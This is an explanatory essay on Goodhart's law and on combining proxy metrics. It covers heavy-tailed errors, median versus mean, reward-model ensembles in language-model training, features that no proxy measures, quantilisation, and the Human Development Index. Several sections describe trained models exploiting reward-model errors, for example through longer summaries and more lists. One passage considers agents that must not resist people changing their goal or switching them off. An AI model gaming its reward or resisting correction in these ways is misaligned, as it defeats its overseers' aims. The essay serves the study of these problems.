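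*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about independent errors. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, this expected value grows without limit.

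The same distinction matters when developers train a language model on a learned proxy and penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the model could reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by occasionally producing an output whose score is far too high. Its outputs would then be no better on average than before.

### When the median beats the mean

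Averaging can make large errors rarer, but it leaves a heavy tail just as heavy. If the probability that an error exceeds a large number x is proportional to 1/x³, the average of five independent errors exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds 5x. The average is 25 times less likely to exceed x than a single error is, but the probability still shrinks as 1/x³. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has an even heavier tail, the average of any number of independent errors is exactly as spread out as a single error.

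The median of five proxies is wrong by more than x only if at least three of them are wrong by more than x in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the probability of this shrinks as 1/x⁹. If the tail of the true values shrinks as 1/x⁵, the mean's error has a heavier tail than the true values, and the median's error has a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's comparison of tails then implies that very strict selection should fail with the mean and succeed with the median.

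A variant of the earlier example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each of five proxies is exactly right for 99% of the candidates and adds an error of between 100 and 1,000 for the other 1%. The errors are independent, and the agent again chooses from 1,000 candidates.

- **Mean.** About 49 candidates receive at least one large error. Even after division by five, the error is at least 20, far more than any difference in true value. The agent picks the candidate with the largest total error, whose expected true value is zero.
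- **Trimmed mean.** The agent drops the highest and lowest of the five scores and averages the rest. This protects against one large error but not two on the same candidate. Among 1,000 candidates, at least one will have two or more large errors about 62% of the time.
- **Median.** At least three proxies must fail on the same candidate to mislead the agent, which happens to any of the 1,000 candidates only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the agent finds the best candidate.

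When errors are normal, the median does worse than the mean because it uses less of the information in the scores. With five independent proxies and the original normal errors, picking by the mean gives an expected true value of about 2.96, and picking by the median gives about 2.86. A trimmed mean usually falls between the two. The median or a trimmed mean is better when a minority of the proxies can be badly wrong about any one option. Neither helps if most of the proxies fail together, because the median then reflects their shared error.

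### Errors that depend on the true value

To find out whether heavy tails are a practical problem, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are language models trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores were approximately normally distributed in most of their samples, and a deliberate search for text with extreme scores didn't find the outliers that their theorem about heavy tails requires. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. If the errors had also been independent of the true value, optimising such proxies harder should have kept improving the answers. Earlier experiments had found that it eventually made answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value.

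They show how easily dependence can spoil the result. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every true value, but almost all extremely high scores go to candidates within one standard deviation of the mean who have large positive errors. However strict the selection, the expected true value doesn't rise above about 1.

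Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replace the assumption of independence with two specific kinds of dependence. In one, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high score threshold m, the expected true value of the options above it is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the true value varies more than the error does, the true value's variance plus its covariance with the error (a + c) is always positive, so raising the threshold raises the true value. This case is called benign because the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score among the top options falls to zero.

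In their other case, errors are heavy-tailed and large ones are more likely when the true value is low. The true value then falls to its minimum as the agent raises the threshold. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what one might expect from the results for independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that, with this general kind of dependence, the true value can fall without limit even if the error has the same mean and variance at every true value.

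Majka and El-Mhamdi describe aggregating metrics as a natural next step and hope that reducing variance will make proxies more robust. Averaging will do this if the errors are mostly specific to each proxy, but it can make the outcome worse if the errors depend on the true value in the same way for every proxy.

Suppose several graders mark down accurate answers because those answers contain more qualifications. Each grader's error is −1.5V plus independent normal noise with variance 1.75, where V is the answer's true value, so the score is −0.5V plus noise. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers by one grader's score gives an expected true value of −1.15. With the average of four graders it is −1.95, and with unlimited graders it is −3.24, because the chosen answer is then the worst of the 1,000. Averaging removes the independent noise, which had partly limited the effect of the graders' shared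 bias on the choice.

### Ensembles of reward models

AI researchers have tested averaging most directly with ensembles of reward models, in which several models score each answer and a rule combines their scores. A simple way to use the combined score is best-of-n, where a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI measures how strongly this optimises the proxy by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. In its summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 on the same scale before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 answers to reach that level.

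In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as the true objective so that they could measure it exactly. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same set of its preferences, varying only the random seed, which set some of the starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

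Coste and colleagues then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. With noisy data, choosing by the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules avoided it. They explain that one reward model can still raise the mean if it gives an answer far too high a score. Adding a fifth model to the first four usually made little difference.

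With reinforcement learning, which optimised more strongly, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed this penalty to be 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members all came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

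The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about the best answers. On a summarisation task, two of the largest reward models with different initial training chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time. Two with the same initial training did so 43% of the time. When the system returned the best of 64 summaries, a still larger reward model preferred it to the original model's summary this often:

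| Reward used for the choice | Preferred to the original summary |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same initial training | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different initial training | 90.0% |
| Median of five, different initial training | 88.9% |

The mean also beat the median on average reward in all twelve of their best-of-n comparisons on two tasks. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that reward models seem to be light-tailed. Neither rule was consistently better under reinforcement learning.

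Varying the reward models' initial training didn't remove the errors they all shared. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Individual reward models produced the same tendencies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the data the reward models learned from, and that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way there. The correlation ρ therefore depends on which options the agent considers, and its search can lead it to options where the errors are shared.

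Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average judgement of the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. Accuracy rose at first and then declined, while the average judgement kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain both the rise and the decline. It proves that the gain from training carries over to the true reward if the proxy is close enough to the true reward, and derives how quickly an ensemble average converges. An error shared by the models stops their average from getting close to the true reward.

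### Pooling models with calibrated weights

An ensemble can also use unequal weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines models through a weighted sum of their log-probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each model's probability to a power and multiplying the results. If the scores are jointly normal, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the models' scores and μ measures how strongly each model favours correct answers on average. With equally good models, accuracy levels off as more are added, for the same reason as in the averaging formula.

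They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored them. They fitted the weights on 200 problems with known solutions and tested them on 1,119 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Random answer | Equal weights | Best simple rule | Calibrated weights |
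|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The "best simple rule" is either a single model's score or the plain sum of all four, whichever did best. Calibrated weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 percentage points when the three weaker models wrote the answers, but gave no gain for the strongest. Part of the gain came from accounting for differences in quality between the scoring models. When Qwen2 wrote the answers, Phi-3.5 received a weight of 35 and Gemma-3 received −9.

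Wang and colleagues also estimated Σ and μ from the 200 problems and put them into the formula. With Qwen2's answers, this gave 62.9%, compared with 57.2% when they ignored the correlations between models. With Gemma-3's answers, it gave only 43.4%, no better than a random answer, while ignoring the correlations gave 47.1%. They attribute this failure to a covariance matrix that was nearly impossible to invert reliably, so small errors in the estimates could change the weights drastically. Fitting the weights directly to the number of correct answers avoided this failure, but it also required problems with known solutions.

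## What if no proxy contains what matters?

Averaging proxies reduces the errors that differ between them, but if every proxy leaves out the same feature of the world, so does the mixture. An agent that maximises the mixture will then usually reduce that feature as far as it can. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for the model behind the earlier example of happiness and beauty.

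In that model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower limit. A cost function determines which states the agent can reach, and the cost rises continuously with every feature. The proxy rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest. The theorem is that if the agent settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower limit.

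To prove it, suppose that the proxy is at its maximum but an unmentioned feature, say beauty, is still above its limit.

1. The agent can reduce beauty slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on beauty.
2. The new state costs less than the old one, so part of the budget is now free.
3. Because the cost changes continuously, the agent can afford a small increase in a feature that the proxy does depend on, say happiness.
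4. The proxy is now higher than before, so it wasn't at its maximum after all.

Neth points out that the proof never uses the true objective, so it also covers proxies that merely correlate with that objective. Suppose only learning matters, a school maximises grades, and learning and grades compete for the same teaching hours. The school will end up with as little learning as possible, however closely the two were correlated before.

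The proof needs the assumption that reducing any feature frees resources for the others. A farmer who cares only about maximising this decade's harvest won't ruin the soil if a good harvest depends on it, but will preserve only as much soil quality as the harvest needs.

### Adding metrics to the mixture

A weighted sum with positive weights rises with every feature that its metrics rise with, so the theorem applies to it as it does to a single proxy. A feature is unmentioned only if none of the metrics depends on it. Adding a metric can therefore reduce the number of unmentioned features and never increases it, but the agent still pushes any that remain to their limits. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this. Judging each option by its worst metric doesn't prevent it either, because the agent can use the freed resources to raise all the metrics at once.

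Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example uses a mixture. The designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They maximise the sum of the first two, leaving out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising the mixture gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two the designers choose to maximise.

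The same happens if the world of happiness (x) and beauty (y) has a third feature, say friendship (z). The limit is now 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20, the true value is x + y + z, and no feature can fall below zero. The agent can measure only happiness and beauty, and gives them equal weight. It starts with 2.5 of each feature, which leaves some of the budget unspent, and it reduces friendship only when it has to.

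| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Friendship (z) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 8.18 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 3.17 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 7.34 |
| 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 6.50 |

The best possible value is 8.21, with 2.74 of each feature. The mixture comes very close to this during optimisation, but ends one point below where it started. The mixture still does much better than maximising happiness alone, which ends at 4.17.

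Adjusting the weights on happiness and beauty can't improve the final result, because equal weights already get the most out of those two features when friendship is zero. Adding even a rough measure of friendship would help more. If friendship gets 12% of the total weight and the other two share the rest equally, the agent ends slightly above 7.5. The ideal weight for friendship is a third, while a weight of 5% or less makes no difference because the agent still reduces friendship to zero.

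The damage from omitting a feature depends heavily on how low that feature can fall. Suppose there are ten features, with the same budget per feature as before, and the mixture covers nine of them equally. It ends at 25.8, only 6% below the best possible value of 27.4. But if the tenth feature could fall to −20, the same mixture would end at about 6, so a mixture can cover 90% of what matters and still lose most of the value.

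Adding a metric can also do harm if it measures only a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal or move on to a terminal goal, which gives a reward of M but commits the agent to a very long unrewarded period. If the proxy also gives M/20 per turn for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there forever. For example, if each visit to the terminal goal takes 1,000 turns, going there yields an average of M/1,000 per turn, a fiftieth of the reward for staying.

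### When does an omission do harm?

Driving a feature to its limit isn't always bad. In one of Neth's examples, happiness takes eight times as many resources to produce as before, and beauty counts double in the true objective. The best achievable state then contains no happiness, so an agent that maximises beauty alone reaches it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, with the lower limits ignored, the set of states within the agent's resources and worth at least a given amount is closed and bounded, whatever that amount. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either beyond the agent's resources or worth less than that amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily harmful, meaning that the final true value falls below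 any given level if a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. The three-feature example satisfies the condition. However low friendship goes, happiness and beauty together can't exceed 6.64. If friendship could fall to −5, the final value would be about 1.64, and each further unit of decline would lower it by about one.

One of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak, because real lower limits may not be low enough for the harm to occur. For example, if the agent starts with 2 of each feature, worth 6 in total, optimising the mixture of happiness and beauty raises the total to 6.50, even though Compactness holds.

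Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worth less than zero, then the states worth at least zero include every state that the available resources allow, and that set is unbounded once one ignores the lower limits. In the world with two features, for example, replacing the true value x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) keeps every score between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. An agent that maximises happiness alone still makes the same mistake, but Compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded objectives cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to prefer bounded ones.

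He proposes two other conditions.

- **Minimal Balance.** In every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower limit. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unmentioned feature is above its limit now, and every affordable state in which it is at its limit is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

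In the three-feature example, Minimal Balance holds for the mixture because the best state contains 2.74 units of friendship. Without friendship, the agent can achieve at most 6.50, so Actual Balance holds from a starting value of 7.5 but not from 6. Both conditions also require less of the true objective than Compactness does, since Minimal Balance only requires that some states are best and Actual Balance only requires that states can be ranked.

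Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem derives harm from it in one step. People can still use it to check a mixture, by asking whether the metrics all ignore something whose complete loss no gain could make up for. Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department may be able to give up a little significance per paper, but no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all of it. Harm can also occur without Actual Balance. An agent that starts with 2 of each feature and maximises happiness alone ends in a state worth 4.17, down from 6, although a different state without friendship would have been worth 6.50.

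Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The ideal loss is the best possible value minus the final value, here 8.21 − 6.50 = 1.71. The actual loss is the starting value minus the final value, here 1.00. If the agent could add an accurate measure of friendship to its mixture, it should be willing to give up as much as 1.71 in value to do so.

### Armstrong's proposal

If people know they have probably left something out of the objective, they could include that knowledge in it. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that loses a point for every turn before it reaches a flag. Its shortest route runs over a baby, so its designers add a 100-point penalty for that. The robot then goes round the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but forgot to list.

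Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. The robot learns that people value about one in six types of object, each a tenth as much as a baby. Each unknown object it runs over then lowers its expected score by 10/6 ≈ 1.67 points. The best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects, for an expected score of about −12.3. If the designers' later corrections show that they keep underestimating how many things they value, the robot can raise its estimate to one in three. Each object then lowers the expected score by 3.33 points, and the robot takes a longer route that crushes only one.

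This mixture over hypotheses about which objects matter gives every object some weight, including those that nobody listed. Armstrong concluded that no Goodhart problem remains if people properly account for all their uncertainty.

He also saw that including "all" the uncertainty is difficult. People might care only that one object of each type survives, or value some objects only in pairs, and the robot's model must allow for this. Some kinds of uncertainty may not fit into any model that people can build now. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how the AI would find out if people wrongly gave some very bad kind of computation a value of zero and included no uncertainty about it. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was still aspirational.

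### Does a mixture of wrong objectives help?

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* answered Armstrong's post. Demski asked why a weighted average of slightly wrong objectives would be safe to maximise if a single slightly wrong objective is dangerous, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski saw that as a difference of degree.

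However, a wrong objective isn't always dangerous. If the mixture differs from the true objective by at most ε for every option, it can undervalue the best option by at most ε and overvalue the selected option by at most ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε. Demski's worry therefore applies to mixtures that are very wrong about some options. Mixing helps if the candidates make their large mistakes about different options, but not if they share the same mistakes.

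Demski argued that maximising expected value is clearly the best anyone can do under uncertainty only if the agent's probabilities are right. This was a reply to the usual defence of the mixture, which leaves out that condition. A weaker assumption, called realisability, is that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that agents in the real world can't count on this, because an agent is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it. Without realisability, an agent that follows Bayes' rule still predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may never settle and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad.

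Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time. Every head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and every tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, heads will typically be ahead or behind by about 100, so the agent will be practically certain of one wrong hypothesis. If the tosses continue, it will eventually become just as certain of the other, and it will keep switching forever. An agent that learns the weights of its mixture in this way may put nearly all the weight on a single wrong metric.

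Demski thinks calibration is a better protection against ordinary noise. A calibrated agent compares its past estimates with the results and corrects any pattern of error it finds. If options with an estimated value above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it lowers its estimates for such options and may instead choose one estimated at 0.98. The agent doesn't need the truth to be among its hypotheses, but it does need a record of similar cases, so calibration is little help with extreme options it has rarely or never tried.

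### Sacrificing the true objective

Even if the true objective is among the candidates, the mixture may sacrifice it completely. Demski points out that a candidate is guaranteed consideration only if its weight is above one half, so even the most probable candidate may get none. Suppose a town asks a program to redesign a park, and the program gives a credence of 0.4 to wildlife, which is the true objective, and 0.3 each to sport and concerts. The program may still choose a design that sacrifices wildlife completely, because wildlife's weight is below one half.

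| Design | Wildlife | Sport | Concerts | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed park | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Paved arena | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The program recommends the arena, which destroys all the wildlife. The mixed park would have kept most of it and scores only 0.02 less.

Armstrong replied that such a sacrifice is much less likely if the true objective falls steeply when a key variable disappears. Suppose most of the value of wildlife lies in having some at all, and the mixed park scores 0.95 on wildlife instead of 0.7. The mixture then gives the mixed park 0.68, and the program recommends it. This works only if the people who write the candidate for wildlife assign most of the value to having some at all.

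The overlap that Demski expects between plausible candidates would also help, and its effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an option that is worthless under the true objective can score at most 1 − d under any rival, and the best option for the true objective scores at least d under every rival. The agent is then certain to reject every worthless option if the true objective's weight is above

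(1 − 2d) / (2 − 2d)

With no overlap (d = 0), this threshold is a half, as Demski said. It falls to a third at d = 0.25 and a sixth at d = 0.4.

Demski doubted that overlap would be enough. The candidates give similar scores to familiar options, because the evidence about what people want comes from those, but their scores for unfamiliar options may differ wildly. There are far more unfamiliar options, and some will probably score extremely well on most candidates and terribly on the rest. An agent that searches hard for the highest average will tend to find them. One commenter argued that the true objective needn't be among the candidates, as long as every option it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one candidate. But Demski pointed out that in a weighted average, high scores on the other candidates can outweigh a very low score on that one.

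The same commenter wanted the agent to ask people before trying anything unusual. Demski agreed that it often would, but said asking would eventually stop being worthwhile. The agent would then maximise whatever mixture remained.

### Constructing the set of candidates

Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realisability. He therefore defined the desired objective as the output of a procedure that applies explicit assumptions about how behaviour reveals values to observations of people. The right objective is then among the candidates by definition, provided the set is large enough. He added that people needn't foresee every problem, as long as they specify something that will identify problems when they occur.

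Demski replied that such an enormous set of candidates may not be available in practice, and that humans don't quite have a utility function. Armstrong's definition guarantees that the result of the procedure is among the candidates, but people can still doubt whether that result is what they care about.

The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on these questions, states that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective. Armstrong makes a similar claim in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, on condition that the agent accounts for all its uncertainty and knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can meet that condition. In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong concedes that the Goodhart problem will always remain if the agent misses some key variables, as the theorem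 about unmentioned features also implies.

### Changing the proxy

If no fixed mixture contains everything that matters, people can change the mixture over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the increase in true value from spending a small amount of resources on it. They propose giving the agent a series of proxies, each containing only the features that are most and least sensitive at the time. The agent keeps all other features constant. Under their assumptions, this process converges to the best possible state.

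Suppose the three-feature world starts with 3.5 units of happiness, 2 of beauty and 1 of friendship, worth 6.5 in total. Friendship is the easiest to increase and happiness the hardest, so the first proxy is the sum of friendship and happiness.

| Proxy | Kept constant | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness + friendship | Beauty | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
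| Happiness + beauty | Friendship | 2.58 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 8.17 |
| Beauty + friendship | Happiness | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 8.20 |

Three proxies in a row thus bring the agent within about 0.01 of the best possible value, although each proxy leaves out a feature.

Neth objects that this requires nearly all the knowledge whose absence made a proxy necessary. People must be able to measure every feature at some point, know how much each one contributes to the true value, and stop the agent from changing the features that the current proxy omits.

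Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that may change the omitted features but never wastes resources. In this case, the proxy should contain the features with the highest sensitivity, and true value rises as long as people update the proxy before the agent moves far. This requires an agent that works slowly compared with the people supervising it and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. If the agent might also waste resources, it could destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

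### Stopping early

Neth also discusses a less demanding strategy of maximising the best available proxy until things start to get worse. In the first three-feature example, the agent would stop near 8.18. People don't need to measure friendship to use this strategy, but they do need to know whether the true value is rising or falling. That can be difficult if the damage appears late or if something else is causing the decline.

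Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require observing the true reward. They treat reward functions as vectors and measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Given an upper bound on this angle, the agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the maximum possible rate times the sine of that bound. With a bound of 30 degrees, it stops once the rate falls below half the maximum.

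In the three-feature example, the angle between the mixture and the true objective is about 35 degrees. An agent that knew this angle would stop as soon as it had used up the spare budget, at a true value of 8.18.

The rule prevented over-optimisation in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it stops optimisation as soon as continuing would reduce any reward function within the angle bound, even if most of the others would still rise. On average, the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward by stopping early, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

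### Quantilisation

An agent can also limit how hard it optimises by choosing at random among good options. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution, for example the top 1%.

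No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times the expected harm from acting like the human, even if neither the proxy nor any other available metric measures that harm. Suppose one in 10,000 human actions would be disastrous. An agent that picks from the top 1% would cause a disaster at most one time in 100, while a maximiser might cause one every time.

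The guarantee depends on a base distribution that is already fairly safe. *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. The agent also needs to know how much risk it can accept. Demski and Garrabrant warn that reducing f may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent suddenly fails. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing f based on an estimate of the proxy's reliability, so a better mixture would justify a smaller f.

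Taylor found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The risk of disaster also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice carries the full one-in-100 risk and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 choices is 63%.

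## Should metrics be added, multiplied or judged by the worst one?

Quantilisation limits how hard an agent pushes its score. An agent can also change how the score combines the metrics. The mixtures so far have been weighted sums, so a large enough gain on one metric could usually make up for any loss on another. This suits goods that can replace each other, but a school can hardly make up for teaching no science by teaching more reading.

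Suppose an education ministry has to choose one of four programmes and cares about average marks in both subjects.

| Programme | Reading | Science | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | **50** | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 45 | **42.4** | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 42.5 | 41.8 | **41.2** | 35 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

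Each rule selects a different programme. The arithmetic mean is the weighted sum with equal weights. The geometric mean of two marks is the square root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/reading + 1/science). The harmonic mean is a mild example of a smoothed minimum, or soft-min, which stays closer to the lower mark but still rises a little when the higher mark does.

The rules differ in how much reading the ministry would give up for one more mark in science. Under programme A, where reading is nine times as high as science, one mark in science is worth one mark in reading by the arithmetic mean, 9 by the geometric mean and 81 by the harmonic mean. By the minimum, no gain in reading makes up for losing a mark in science. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, treats such rules as a single family:

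M = [average of m^(1 − 1/σ)]^(1/(1 − 1/σ))

The average is over the metrics m. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one metric can replace another. A very large σ gives the arithmetic mean, and σ close to zero gives approximately the minimum. In between, σ = 1 gives the geometric mean (as a limit) and σ = 1/2 gives the harmonic mean. One unit of the lower metric is worth (higher/lower)^(1/σ) units of the higher one.

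The ministry could also choose programme B with a weighted sum that counts science between 1.5 and 2 times as much as reading. But it would then give science the same weight in schools where science is already excellent. The other rules adjust the weight of science relative to reading according to how well each school already does in both. They can also select a balanced option in a hollow of the Pareto frontier, such as (4, 4) in the earlier example.

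A ministry that multiplies metrics has to know what zero means on each scale, but the choice of unit doesn't matter. Multiplying all science marks by 100 leaves the ranking by geometric mean unchanged, though it may change the ranking by arithmetic mean. Adding 50 to every science mark leaves the ranking by arithmetic mean unchanged, but programme A, which scores 90 and 60, now has the highest geometric mean. A ministry that uses the minimum has to know both the zero and the unit.

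These rules suit metrics that measure components of the objective better than metrics that are rival candidates for it, of which only one will count. The geometric mean also ranks outcomes that involve no uncertainty in the same order as the sum of the scores' logarithms, so Harsanyi's theorem allows it if each metric's utility is the logarithm of its score.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP rescales each to run from 0 to 1, using the logarithm of income. Until 2010 it took the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and since then it has taken the geometric mean. According to the *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010), the change was meant to reduce how far a high score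 in one dimension can make up for a low score in another.

Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one changes the Human Development Index only slightly for most countries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin's 2023 scores as 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean would be 0.525. UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean within education to combine the years of school that adults have completed (0.213 for Benin) with the years that children can expect (0.578). It allows full substitution between the two because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. A geometric mean would have lowered Benin's education score to 0.351.

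Francisco Rodríguez, then UNDP's head of research on the index, defended the change by arguing that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should put more effort into health than before. Under the arithmetic mean, a given improvement in health adds the same amount to the index however bad health has become. He also calculated, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that the new formula lowered Africa's score only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

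The strongest criticism came from the economist Martin Ravallion. His paper *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy in the index. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

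The formula explains the low figure. With the limits UNDP used in 2010, a year of life is worth

income × ln(income/163) / (life expectancy − 20)

Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life in Zimbabwe was worth about $0.50 of income. The country's life expectancy was 47, and its average income was about $176, barely above the $163 that UNDP scored as zero. Because the income score was almost zero, a tiny rise in income increased it by a large percentage, and the geometric mean depends on percentage changes in each score. Under the arithmetic mean with the same limits, a year of life is worth about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

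Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be), not their welfare. In a rich country an extra dollar adds almost nothing to capabilities, so a year of life looks very expensive there. The economist Sudhir Anand raised a related objection, that a year of life now adds less to the index in a poor country than in a rich one. Fleurbaey thinks it should, since people would rather live an extra year with good schools and incomes. Priority for poor countries belongs in a further step that combines the countries' scores, which UNDP doesn't carry out.

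Neither reply removes the dependence on the zero point. If UNDP had set the minimum income at $100, Zimbabwe's index would have been almost twice as high, and a year of life there would have been worth about $3.70. Fleurbaey accepts that the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero, and recommends either justifying each zero with a strong argument or checking that the conclusions don't depend on it. Ravallion accepted that perfect substitution had been a dubious feature of the old index, but argued in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that UNDP could have relaxed it by using Satya Chakravarty's index, which applies diminishing returns to each score and then adds them up. Schooling had the opposite problem to longevity. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the new index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic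 return.

So both sides agreed that one good shouldn't replace another at a fixed rate. The problem was choosing a formula for its general shape without checking the trade-off rates it implied in particular countries.

### A thousand things that might matter

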